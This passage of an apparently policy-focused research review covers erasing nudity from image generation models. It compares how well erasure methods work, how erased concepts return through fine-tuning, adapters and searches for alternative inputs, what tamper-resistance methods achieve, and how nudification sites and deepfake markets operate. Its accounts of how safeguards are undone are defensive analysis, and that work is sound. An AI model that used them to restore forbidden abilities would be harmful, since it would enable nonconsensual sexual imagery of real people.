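Other researchers got different results from the same method. In the paper on Unified Concept Editing, which used the same prompts, Erased Stable Diffusion removed only 64 per cent of the nudity and Unified Concept Editing removed 49 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that Erased Stable Diffusion achieved a reduction of just 6 per cent on these prompts. They used each method to erase nudity, violence and horror together, with fourteen keywords, and counted all three subjects. They suspect that Erased Stable Diffusion needs separate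 settings for each concept. A percentage from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work for another developer.

Chen and colleagues' comparison covers 5,637 prompts from four collections. Three experts labelled the original model's pictures, and the team chose the automatic classifier that agreed best with their labels. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion removed 92 per cent of the unsafe pictures. Among the methods that change the weights, AdvUnlearn removed the most, at 71 per cent, while Unified Concept Editing removed 26 per cent. On hostile prompts for nudity alone, AdvUnlearn removed 92 per cent and Unified Concept Editing 49 per cent.

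Kumar and colleagues give figures for a more recent open-weight model, FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs. They report image quality as FID, a score that compares the statistics of two large collections of pictures. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Detections of nudity | Fall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | | 21.3 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 67% | 21.8 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 173 | 71% | 30.7 |
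| BLOCK | 153 | 75% | 22.8 |

BLOCK removed slightly more detections than Unified Concept Editing and damaged the pictures much less. EraseAnything, an earlier method for this kind of model, preserved picture quality best. All three methods left at least a quarter of the detections. On another recent model, BLOCK reduced the success rate of hostile prompts only from 67 to 36 per cent.

### Damage to harmless subjects

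A good overall quality score can hide damage to subjects close to the erased one. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) erased a subject such as "cat" and then prompted the model for lookalikes such as tigers, using more than ten prompts per subject and ten pictures per prompt.

| Method | Erased subject still appears | Synonyms still work | Lookalikes still work |
|---|---|---|---|
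| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

Unified Concept Editing hardly harmed the lookalikes, but it left the erased subject in two out of five pictures. Receler erased far more than Erased Stable Diffusion while doing almost the same damage, so some methods balance erasure and damage better than others.

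*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts that combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials, generating four pictures for each prompt. All six methods made the model worse at drawing subjects that should have been unaffected. The original model drew these correctly about 92 per cent of the time, and the edited models only 53 to 68 per cent. Erasure was also incomplete, because after a broad category such as "vehicle" was removed, the model could often still draw its members, such as cars. Sometimes a property of the erased object moved to something else. After "couch" was erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

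Saha and colleagues left people out of their prompts, so their figures don't show how erasure affects images of swimmers or breastfeeding mothers. Chen and colleagues come closer to testing this. They compared how much each method reduced exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks with how much it reduced feet, armpits and bellies. SalUn reduced the harmless parts by about six percentage points more than the intimate ones, which Chen and colleagues think happened because it treated the whole body as nudity.

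The usual quality tests would not reveal this kind of damage. They use captions of everyday scenes, drawn from a collection that Gandikota and colleagues note contains no nudity. A model could pass such a test and still be unable to illustrate a leaflet on breast examination.

Erasing many subjects at once harms image quality further. In the tests of Unified Concept Editing, removing 100 artists' styles left the quality score (lower is better) almost unchanged, at 15.1 compared with 14.5 for the original model. Removing 500 raised it to 72.4. A developer who wanted to erase nudity along with the names of thousands of celebrities would probably see a similar loss of quality.

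### Steering away or removing

A model that draws a landscape when asked for a nude after the concept has been erased may have lost the ability to draw nudes, or it may still have that ability but no longer connect the word to the picture. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance.

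The mathematics of Unified Concept Editing suggests that it works by avoidance, because it rewrites only the tables that connect words to images and leaves the layers that draw the body unchanged. Lu and colleagues tested the idea on seven methods, using ten kinds of object and three art styles but not nudity. They first asked for the erased concept by name, then searched for other inputs that might bring it back.

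| Method | Concept appears when named | Concept appears after the search | Unrelated concepts still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, word-linking layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All five methods appear to work when the user names the concept. After the search, the concept came back in most pictures from models edited with the two methods that change only the word-linking layers. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept, resisted the search best. Gradient ascent and STEREO also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so deeper removal seems to harm more of what the model should still be able to draw.

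The replacement pictures also differed. As gradient ascent grew stronger, the model tended to produce one neighbouring subject, as if it were still guided towards the old one but missed slightly. Erased Stable Diffusion produced a wide variety of pictures, much like a model given no prompt. This fits the idea that the model was no longer guided towards the erased subject but still had knowledge of it.

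Lu and colleagues also gave the models visual clues instead of words. The model treated with STEREO, which had withstood the search for other inputs, produced the erased concept in up to 21 per cent of cases. The model treated with Unified Concept Editing did so in up to 62 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the original model. One of these visual tests is less informative because the classifier judged the whole picture, including a part that the researchers had supplied. Every method, even gradient ascent, scored between 62 and 69 per cent on it.

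The evidence on nudity comes from Xiang and colleagues, who compared ordinary requests with a test that uses no text and applied their stricter counting rule to both.

| Method | Nudity on ordinary requests | Nudity in the test without text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 2.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0% | 41.5% | 14.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 44.9% | 15.4 |
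| SalUn | 0% | 47.5% | 31.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 15.5 |

The older methods almost eliminated nudity on ordinary requests but made almost no difference when the test did not use words. Some scored higher than the unedited model, but the percentages suggest a sample of only 118 cases, so the gap between 42.4 and 47.5 per cent is six cases. AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which train against hostile prompts, did not help here either, presumably because that training used text.

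A separate experiment on Van Gogh's style shows that VisualErase depends mainly on training without captions. When Xiang and colleagues trained the model only with captions, the style returned in 66 per cent of text-free tests. It returned in 2 per cent when they trained only without captions, and in none when they did both.

VisualErase's perfect score warrants some caution because the same team designed both the text-free test and the method that passes it, and tried both on an image model from 2022. VisualErase also isn't unlearning in the strict sense, because it trains the network to turn a half-finished nude into a clothed figure, whereas a model that had never seen a nude would have no special response to one. It may be a deeper kind of steering that responds to the picture as well as the word.

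Steering still offers some protection against people who type only ordinary requests. But under the European ban, providers are expected to foresee that people may reword requests to get around a safeguard, so testing only ordinary requests would give a provider weak evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

These nudity counts also leave out the user who starts with a photograph of a colleague, because the benchmarks mostly measure what a model generates from a written prompt alone. A method that mainly changes the response to words may protect the person in the photograph less than its score suggests. A developer who relies on erasure would need to test it on photographs of volunteers.

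## Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and enough training can undo any safeguard in its weights. But safeguards differ in how much training that takes. Almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can restore what the developer removed if it takes only a few minutes, but far fewer people will if it takes weeks and a large collection of pictures.

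### Relearning cost

Relearning cost is the training needed to restore a removed ability, as a percentage of the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it. Suppose a model that has never seen a bicycle needs 10,000 training steps to draw one well. (In each step, the computer shows the model a few examples and slightly adjusts its weights.) A developer erases bicycles from another model, and a user restores them in 200 steps. The relearning cost is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2 per cent, so the erased model must have kept nearly everything it needed to draw a bicycle. A relearning cost of 100 per cent would mean that it needed as much training as the model that had never seen one.

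In both cases a user can eventually restore the ability, and the two may also look the same in tests of what the model draws on the day of release. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) defines a formal measure of relearning effort that depends on how badly the model now performs on the forgotten material and how hard it is to train the model back. Two models can perform equally badly on that material today while one is much easier to retrain. The paper's proofs assume a simple, bowl-shaped error surface, which large neural networks do not have.

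Measuring how easily a model relearns what it was made to forget requires a comparison with a model retrained without that material. *UnAct* (2026) reports such a comparison for a program that sorts pictures into classes. The researchers made the program forget one class by two different methods, and also retrained a version without that class. They then trained all three versions on a few pictures of the missing class. After five steps, the two unlearned versions recognised 87.3 and 33.6 per cent of the class's pictures, and the retrained version recognised none.

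*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a similar recovery in a language model, whose score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to 0 after unlearning and returned to 78.2 after relearning.

The percentage can mislead on its own. If a model can learn a subject from nothing in 300 steps, relearning it at 100 per cent still takes only 300 steps. How many pictures and how much expertise a user needs also matter, and a step in one experiment may use many more pictures than a step in another.

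### Erased concepts that return by accident

Some erased concepts come back when nobody is trying to restore them. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless pictures of other subjects. For example, a model that had 100 celebrities erased was then trained on pictures of different celebrities. The study used automatic classifiers to measure how often the erased subject appeared. The table gives results for five of the methods on the older version.

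| Method | 100 celebrities, before and after | Three kinds of object, before and after | Violence, hate, self-harm and harassment, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

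Unified Concept Editing, which calculates new weights for the layers linking words to images, held up best. But it had removed little of the violent and hateful material to begin with, so little could return. Some models also drew an erased object when asked for something else, such as one that produced a car when asked for an aeroplane.

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified, linear image model. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in certain directions, and the erased concept corresponds to others. They proved that the push back towards the erased concept is at least

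2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here α is the share of the half-finished picture that is signal rather than noise, and γ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). With α at 0.19, the minimum push is 1.8 when the overlap is complete and 0.18 when it is 0.01, because the minimum scales with the square root of the overlap. It reaches zero only when the directions are exactly perpendicular, and the directions learned from ordinary pictures of people are unlikely to be perpendicular to everything a model has learned about bodies. The researchers leave open whether the proof extends to real image models, which are not linear.

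*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that fine-tuning on harmless data could also bring back suppressed nudity. It warns that companies offering fine-tuning as a hosted service face the same problem, even though their customers never receive the weights.

*Erased but Recoverable* gives more recent figures for nudity. The researchers used seven methods, including their own, SHACE, to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then fine-tuned each model on four photographs of a dog, using three common techniques. The last column gives the range across those techniques.

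| Method | Requests producing nudity before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 70–83% |
| SPM | 44% | 52–60% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 44% | 34–57% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 28% | 53–58% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 17–30% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 12–14% |
| SHACE | 2% | 2–6% |

The detector's full list of failures includes bare feet, armpits and bellies, so these rates overstate how often intimate parts appeared.

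After fine-tuning, Unified Concept Editing's failure rate barely changed in the celebrity test but roughly doubled in the nudity test. A celebrity's likeness depends heavily on a name, which the method can redirect, but image models often produce nudity even when the request doesn't mention it. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that blocks celebrity likenesses will also block nudity.

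Co-Erasing shows that a test on release day can reveal little about how a safeguard will hold up after fine-tuning. At first, Co-Erasing and SHACE both produced nudity on 2 per cent of ordinary requests. But after the model was fine-tuned to draw one particular dog, Co-Erasing's failure rate on requests that researchers had designed to bring nudity back rose from 12 per cent to as much as 77 per cent.

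### Deliberate retraining

Someone who wants the erased subject back can train the model on pictures of it. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful pictures largely restored an erased model's unsafe abilities. That is very little work for anyone who can fine-tune a model. Measuring how relearning compares with learning from scratch would require the same training on a model that had never seen such pictures.

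The evidence on trained refusals comes mostly from language models. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, describe refusals as especially vulnerable once a model is fine-tuned further, and investigate whether the original safety-training data helps explain this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, review earlier attempts to make language models resist tampering and conclude that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo them.

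An older explanation is that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. A model trained to refuse can still produce what it refuses to provide, so further training only has to remove the wrapper. An image model trained to answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture probably has the same weakness, because that training does little to remove its ability to draw the forbidden one.

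### Filtered language models

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a language model would be harder to retrain if it had never learned the unwanted material. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons and used fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter first searched each document for listed terms. One version removed every document that contained enough of them, about 8 per cent of the main training text. In another, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text.

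The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly defeated those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

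This was still little training in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect finding good training text to be harder. The collection they used has 24,453 documents, and its makers say that it and related test material cost more than $200,000 to prepare. Text that was actually dangerous might be even harder to assemble.

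The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt, and more filtering would not fix this. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no combination of filtering and safeguards the researchers tested withstood both retraining and text supplied in the prompt.

### Why pictures may be easier to restore

These results apply only partly to images. The specialist text in the biology experiment was hard to obtain, but pictures of nude adults are plentiful, and recognising them takes no scientific training. A developer who removes nudity from the training data therefore doesn't leave the user with the same shortage.

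O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that a model gets from a small part of that data. They found it much less reliable against tendencies such as producing abusive language, which a model can pick up from many sources. Drawing an unclothed body falls somewhere between the two. It requires visual details that clothed pictures don't show, but a filtered model still learns about skin, poses, lighting and the general shape of a body, so it has less left to learn than a language model that has never read about a subject.

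Creţu and colleagues found that even a simulated perfect filter did not stop fine-tuning from adding a missing cartoon cat to an image model. This is compatible with the biology results. A perfectly filtered model never had the ability, so by definition it needs 100 per cent of the training required to learn it from scratch, and the cat was quicker to learn from scratch than the biology.

Teaching a model nudity probably takes more training than teaching it the cat, because bodies vary far more, and the filtering of Stable Diffusion 2.0 frustrated people who wanted sexual images. So filtering probably makes an image model harder to retrain for nudity than refusals or ordinary erasure do. The size of the difference is uncertain, because none of these studies compares retraining for nudity in filtered and erased copies of the same image model.

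Even a high relearning cost is a weaker safeguard when people can share adapters, because only one person has to pay it. Suppose someone spends £2,000 worth of computing and labour to restore an ability, then gives away an adapter that 10,000 people download. That is 20 pence per user, and the users don't need to know how to retrain a model. Somebody could also share a retrained model in the biology case, but they would first have to obtain the specialist text.

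A filtered image model can also use what the user supplies, such as a face in a reference photograph, much as the language models used a passage in the prompt.

### Training a model to resist

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard keeps working after someone fine-tunes the model or edits its weights. Several teams have tried to build it in by simulating that fine-tuning before the developer releases the weights.

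Li, Gu and colleagues call their method ResAlign. During erasure, it repeatedly estimates what the model would become if somebody fine-tuned it, and adjusts the present weights to make

H(now) + aR + b[H(later) − H(now)]

as small as possible. H measures the model's harmful ability, R measures damage to its harmless abilities, and "later" means after the simulated fine-tuning. The developer chooses a and b to set the importance of each part. Suppose one candidate model has a harm score of 1 now and 6 later, while another has 2 now and 3 later, and both do equal damage to harmless abilities. A developer who looks only at the present chooses the first. With b set to 1, the first scores 1 + 5 = 6 and the second scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the method prefers the second. To avoid preparing for only one kind of fine-tuning, it varies the simulated pictures, techniques and settings.

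SHACE prevents erasure from altering certain attention heads, small components of an image model that help relate the words of a request to parts of the picture. These are the heads that ordinary fine-tuning changes least. The researchers reasoned that later fine-tuning tends to bring them back towards their original behaviour, so any erasure stored there would be fragile.

Their test on guns supports the method more clearly than the explanation. Without protected heads, the share of requests that produced a gun rose from 0 to 34 per cent after fine-tuning on the dog. Protecting the 30 most stable heads limited the share to 6 per cent, but protecting 30 randomly chosen heads limited it to 4 per cent. Protecting the stable heads worked better only on one set of hostile requests, where guns appeared 16 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when the random heads were protected.

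ResAlign and SHACE have the best results for nudity in the dog test. ResAlign's result is especially useful because a rival team obtained it. The published rates for both methods are all multiples of 2 per cent, which would fit a test of only 50 requests, so SHACE's rise from 2 to 6 per cent may be just two more pictures. On hostile requests, SHACE's failure rate rose from 14 per cent to between 26 and 32 per cent, while ResAlign's stayed close to 40 per cent.

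The protections seem to affect harmless users only slightly. On FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, SHACE scored 33.1 before fine-tuning, almost the same as Erased Stable Diffusion, and ResAlign scored 37.0. Both protected models learned to draw a particular dog, person or vase about as well as the original. However, a developer would have to repeat SHACE's search for stable heads on each new model. The tests also used Stable Diffusion versions from 2022.

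These results apply to accidental loss of safeguards. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that neither SHACE nor similar erasure methods can guarantee protection when somebody trains directly on the erased subject. The protection is still worthwhile for people who only want to fine-tune a model to draw their dog, because it stops them from unknowingly creating and sharing a less safe version.

Other teams have designed models to resist deliberate retraining. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) noticed that a model made to forget nudity relearns it partly through harmless related concepts it has kept, such as skin. They tried to make those concepts degrade if someone retrains the model on the erased subject.

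The method uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight affects the model's error. A training step moves the weights against the gradient. The developer tries to make the gradient for the erased subject small, so that relearning starts slowly, and to make it point away from the gradient for harmless pictures. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for the erased subject and (−0.5, 1) for harmless pictures. A relearning step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). The error falls by about 0.1 on the erased subject but rises by about 0.05 on harmless pictures. If this continued, the user could not recover the forbidden subject without making the model worse at harmless pictures.

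Gao and colleagues tested the approach on two Stable Diffusion models. It would also hinder lawful users. An adult performer who fine-tuned a protected model on pictures of herself could ruin its ability to draw skin, and so could a medical illustrator, because the pictures trigger the safeguard regardless of the person's reasons for using them.

*Patronus* (2025) trains the model against simulated fine-tuning on unsafe pictures, with a separate training term to preserve harmless abilities. *GIFT* (2025) reports better resistance to malicious fine-tuning than Erased Stable Diffusion and an earlier tamper-resistance method, including for explicit content, while keeping safe concepts usable. But *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four tamper-resistance methods on art styles and image classification. It found that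 the protection often shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the fine-tuning differed from what the defender had expected.

That is a serious problem for an open-weight release, because the developer has to choose the simulated fine-tuning before release and cannot update the copies people have downloaded. A developer who reports tamper resistance should therefore say which kinds of fine-tuning the model withstood and for how long. The tests should include some kinds that the safeguard's designers did not choose.

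### "Significant technical modification"

The European ban covers a general image system only if people can obtain the forbidden material "without requiring significant technical modification". It is still unclear whether loading a ready-made adapter counts as such a modification. The table applies if the release counts as a complete system and meets the ban's conditions other than those on the adequacy of safeguards.

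| The system on release | If loading an adapter is significant | If loading an adapter is not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Readily makes nudes of real people | The ban applies unless the safeguards are adequate | The ban applies unless the safeguards are adequate |
| Erased, but unrelated adapters bring nudity back | The ban probably does not apply | The ban may apply, because published research makes this foreseeable |
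| Filtered, but an adapter made for nudity restores it | The ban probably does not apply | The ban may apply, though the developer can argue that filtering was adequate |

If loading an adapter counts as significant, erasure with a relearning cost of 2 per cent could be enough, provided it withstands ordinary and reworded requests. The developer would have little legal reason to pay for deeper removal, even if an adapter that undid the erasure appeared the next day.

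If loading an adapter does not count, the effort needed for relearning matters a great deal, because an adapter that takes an evening to make is more foreseeable than one that takes months. But no safeguard in the weights can rule out every adapter, so a regulator who demanded such a safeguard would in effect forbid the open release of capable image systems. The ban does not have to go that far, since its explanatory text accepts measures that sufficiently reduce the risk.

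A regulator could instead judge the modification by how much work went into the adapter. In the bicycle example, 200 steps of training would hardly be a significant modification, while 10,000 steps with a specially collected set of pictures probably would be. This approach would reward developers for removing an ability more thoroughly, but it would be harder to apply, since the regulator would need to know how somebody made the adapter, or commission a test to find out.

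Adapters made for dogs or film styles are a separate problem, because their makers weren't trying to restore nudity. If one of them brings it back, the fault lies largely in the original erasure. A developer can check for this before release by fine-tuning copies of the model on several harmless subjects and testing each copy for nudity. Research on accidental return has been public since 2024, so a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such a failure.

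The person loading an adapter may not know what it contains. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) warns that adapters can contain real people's identities or sexual material that uploaders don't disclose, and that the sites sharing them still rely heavily on uploaders' descriptions and sample pictures. It proposes software that examines an adapter to find what it was trained to generate. A regulator would need a similar test to decide whether an adapter restored a missing ability or merely exposed one the developer had failed to remove.

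## Where the images are made, and whether obstacles reduce their number

A safeguard that experts can undo may still prevent a lot of abuse if most offenders are not experts. But someone who can't retrain an image model can download an adapter that somebody else trained, or get a paid website or a stranger on a forum to make the image. How much abuse an obstacle prevents therefore depends on how easily people can get this help, and on what they do when one source of it is no longer available.

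### From published weights to a paying customer

Kamachee and colleagues describe how these images usually come to be made. A developer publishes a model's weights, and hosting sites distribute them. Other people adapt the model to make sexual images and upload their versions to the same sites. Website operators then offer an adapted model through a simple web page and charge for its output. Someone with enough skill can run the adapted model at home instead.

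On this route, a few developers supply many users. Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten popular families of open-weight video models in online discussion groups. Two families accounted for 86 per cent of the results in groups devoted to sexual material, compared with 40 per cent in general groups. Search results are a crude measure of use, but they suggest that decisions by a handful of developers affect a large part of the abuse.

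Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, count more than 200 nudification tools that build on open-source models. Their share of all nudification services is hard to estimate because visitors to a nudification website can't see which model it uses.

A website's operator, like someone who shares an adapter, does the skilled work for every user. Refusals or erasure in the weights will therefore protect the colleague from a man who uses a website only if they also stop its operator.

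### Adapters that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the supply of downloadable models that depict real people. On one large hosting site, where uploaders can tag a model as showing a celebrity, it found 34,439 models with that tag, four-fifths of them adapters. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Monthly uploads grew from almost nothing in November 2022 to nearly 2,400 in December 2024.

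They also labelled a smaller set of models from two sites by hand, using the models' names and descriptions. Of the 2,083 models that depicted real people, 96 per cent depicted women. Some people whom uploaders tagged as celebrities were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures measure supply, not abuse. One download may lead to thousands of images or to none, and some users may only want an ordinary portrait of an actor. About 15 per cent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words. The count also leaves out adapters exchanged privately.

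A small number of people supplied much of this material. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. A site could slow the growth in new models by banning its most active uploaders.

People who cannot train an adapter can pay for one. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 requests on a hosting site where users offered virtual currency for images or models. The study confirmed that 323 of the requests concerned real people. The reward was paid out for 84 per cent of all requests. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* describes 593 offers of AI-generated sexual material on an ordinary freelance site, where some sellers would train a custom model.

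### Websites that require no skill

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudification websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. The customer only has to upload a photograph and click, and an image can cost as little as six US cents. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing association, most such sites pay commissions of up to 50 per cent to people who bring in customers, and some let others build new sites on top of their service.

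*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), contains the largest recent count. It covers 181 websites that alter pictures of real people, including face-swapping and general editing tools that lack safeguards. The table compares it with an earlier count by the analysis company Graphika and one in ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*.

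| Period | Websites | Monthly visitors, all sites | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 | 24 million | 710,000 |
| May 2025 | 31 | 21 million | 680,000 |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40 million | 220,000 |

The last count includes many more small sites, so the increase does not show that demand doubled. Someone who visits three sites may also be counted three times, and not every visit produces an image. But even the lowest figure is far larger than the number of people who could plausibly retrain a model themselves.

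ISD also estimated how people reached the ten busiest sites. About half the visits were direct, a quarter came from search engines and 16 per cent from links on other websites. Social media accounted for 3.6 per cent and display advertising for 2.7 per cent. These figures may understate what removing advertisements would achieve, because a person who discovers a site through an advertisement and returns the next day counts as a direct visitor. ISD found more than 600 identical advertisements for one tool on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025.

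ISD found at least 12 groups of websites that each appeared to have a single operator, and one internet company delivered the pages of 58 per cent of the sample. ISD does not suggest that this company knew what the sites were doing. The company could disrupt a hundred sites at once by withdrawing its service, though their operators could move to another supplier.

### What forum users make and ask for

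Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on an anonymous forum where people request and exchange sexual images. They identified 24,105 AI-generated or altered items, about a third of them videos. By their count, 56 per cent depicted people who were not celebrities.

That percentage is uncertain. Their software treated AI-generated sexual pictures as depictions of real people, so some of the faces it did not recognise may have been invented. It also correctly distinguished celebrities from other people in only 88 of 100 test images. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, reached a similar conclusion from the text alone. They read 1,000 posts that opened discussions on the same board. In 86 per cent, the poster asked for a synthetic intimate image, and most of the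 targets seemed to be private individuals such as partners, colleagues and classmates.

Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each item. It attributed about 42 per cent of the fully generated pictures to one family of open-weight models and two-thirds of the videos to another. The developer of the video models had reported filtering sexual material out of the training data but published almost no detail about the filter. It may have been weak, or adapters may have restored what it removed. The detector could not reliably identify the source of photographs in which only the clothing had changed, so the researchers excluded them. This gap is important because removing clothes from photographs is the basic service of nudification websites.

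*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared a different board on the same forum with six groups on a large discussion site. On the forum, experienced users disliked paid apps and taught newcomers to run models at home. Three-quarters of resource requests were for tools to do this. In the discussion groups, promoters steered people to paid apps, often to earn credits. Two-thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link.

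People can move from one group to the other. Of the 172 named forum users who shared generated images, 71 had first taken part in some other way, and 40 of those 71 had previously exchanged messages with somebody who gave technical help. This does not prove that the help led them to start sharing images, and the figures leave out the more than 95 per cent of posts that were anonymous. Still, they are a reason for hosting sites to remove instructions as well as models.

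Medeiros and colleagues recorded answers to only 62 of 17,702 requests for images. Their software was least accurate at classifying the purpose of a post, so it probably missed some answers. Even so, most people who asked a stranger seem to have received nothing. They then had to learn to make the images themselves, pay for them or give up, and there is no way to tell from a forum archive how many gave up.

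A single board also does not represent offenders in general. Medeiros and colleagues' software labelled 6,098 posts as requests for celebrities and 190 as requests for people the user knew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found almost the reverse on the other board.

### The audit of the European Parliament

The audit of the European Parliament by Shultz and colleagues gives another partial view, of public websites. They searched sites known for deepfake pornography as well as leaked pictures of celebrities or intrusive photographs of women. They ran the searches between 26 and 30 September 2026 and classified what the results contained without downloading any images.

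| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual picture on a live page | 8 |
| A page linking the member's portrait or biography to a generation tool | 22 |
| A live page with the member's name, source pictures or a request | 11 |
| A result whose content had gone, or may never have existed | 37 |
| A result from a site that had closed, for example after a seizure | 26 |

The rows add up to 104, although only 50 members appear, because many members fall into several categories. The two largest categories contain no live material and mainly show that search engines keep outdated results.

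The audit could miss pictures that people kept to themselves, sent to a friend or posted in a closed group. Eight is therefore a minimum for the number of members depicted in this way, while 50 is a broader measure of exposure. Neither figure distinguishes pictures made on a website from those made on a private computer.

### When a model, a market or a payment route closes

Stable Diffusion gives the most direct evidence on how a developer's choices affect later use. Kamachee and colleagues counted its variants with sexual tags on one hosting site and found 37,075 for the first generation. The second generation, whose developer had filtered the training data, had 186. A 2023 successor, which seems to have been trained on sexual material again, had 19,015.

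The fall from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 overstates the effect of filtering. For every 100 ordinary variants, there were 49 sexual ones in the first generation and 20 in the second, which implies about 76,000 ordinary variants of the first generation and only about 900 of the second. People had therefore largely rejected the second generation for every purpose. Filtering probably did make it less attractive for sexual images, but the first generation remained available, so the comparison cannot show how many people stopped making such images and how many used the older model.

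A leading hosting site's ban on models that recreate real people had similarly mixed results. The site introduced the ban in May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment companies. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to another site, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests for their removal. If these models were among those Hawkins and colleagues had counted, they made up about 15 per cent of that total.

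The rest did not necessarily disappear. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the sexual models that forum users shared in early 2026 came through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63 per cent of the archive's models at least once, yet people could still download them. But a sample of working links includes only models that survived, so it can't show what proportion the ban eliminated. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in forum discussion of such resources two months after the ban, which may indicate displacement.

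Payment companies had helped to bring about that ban, which suggests that they have most influence over a business with many lawful customers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that the same site turned to cryptocurrency after its card processor withdrew. ISD found that some nudification websites already use cryptocurrency, through payment pages that look like ordinary card checkouts, which makes it harder for card companies to identify and drop the merchant. Payment companies have no influence over someone who runs a free model on his own computer, because he doesn't pay anyone.

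Other interventions were followed by measurable falls in promotion or demand:

- ISD easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June. General editing apps that people can misuse were still there.
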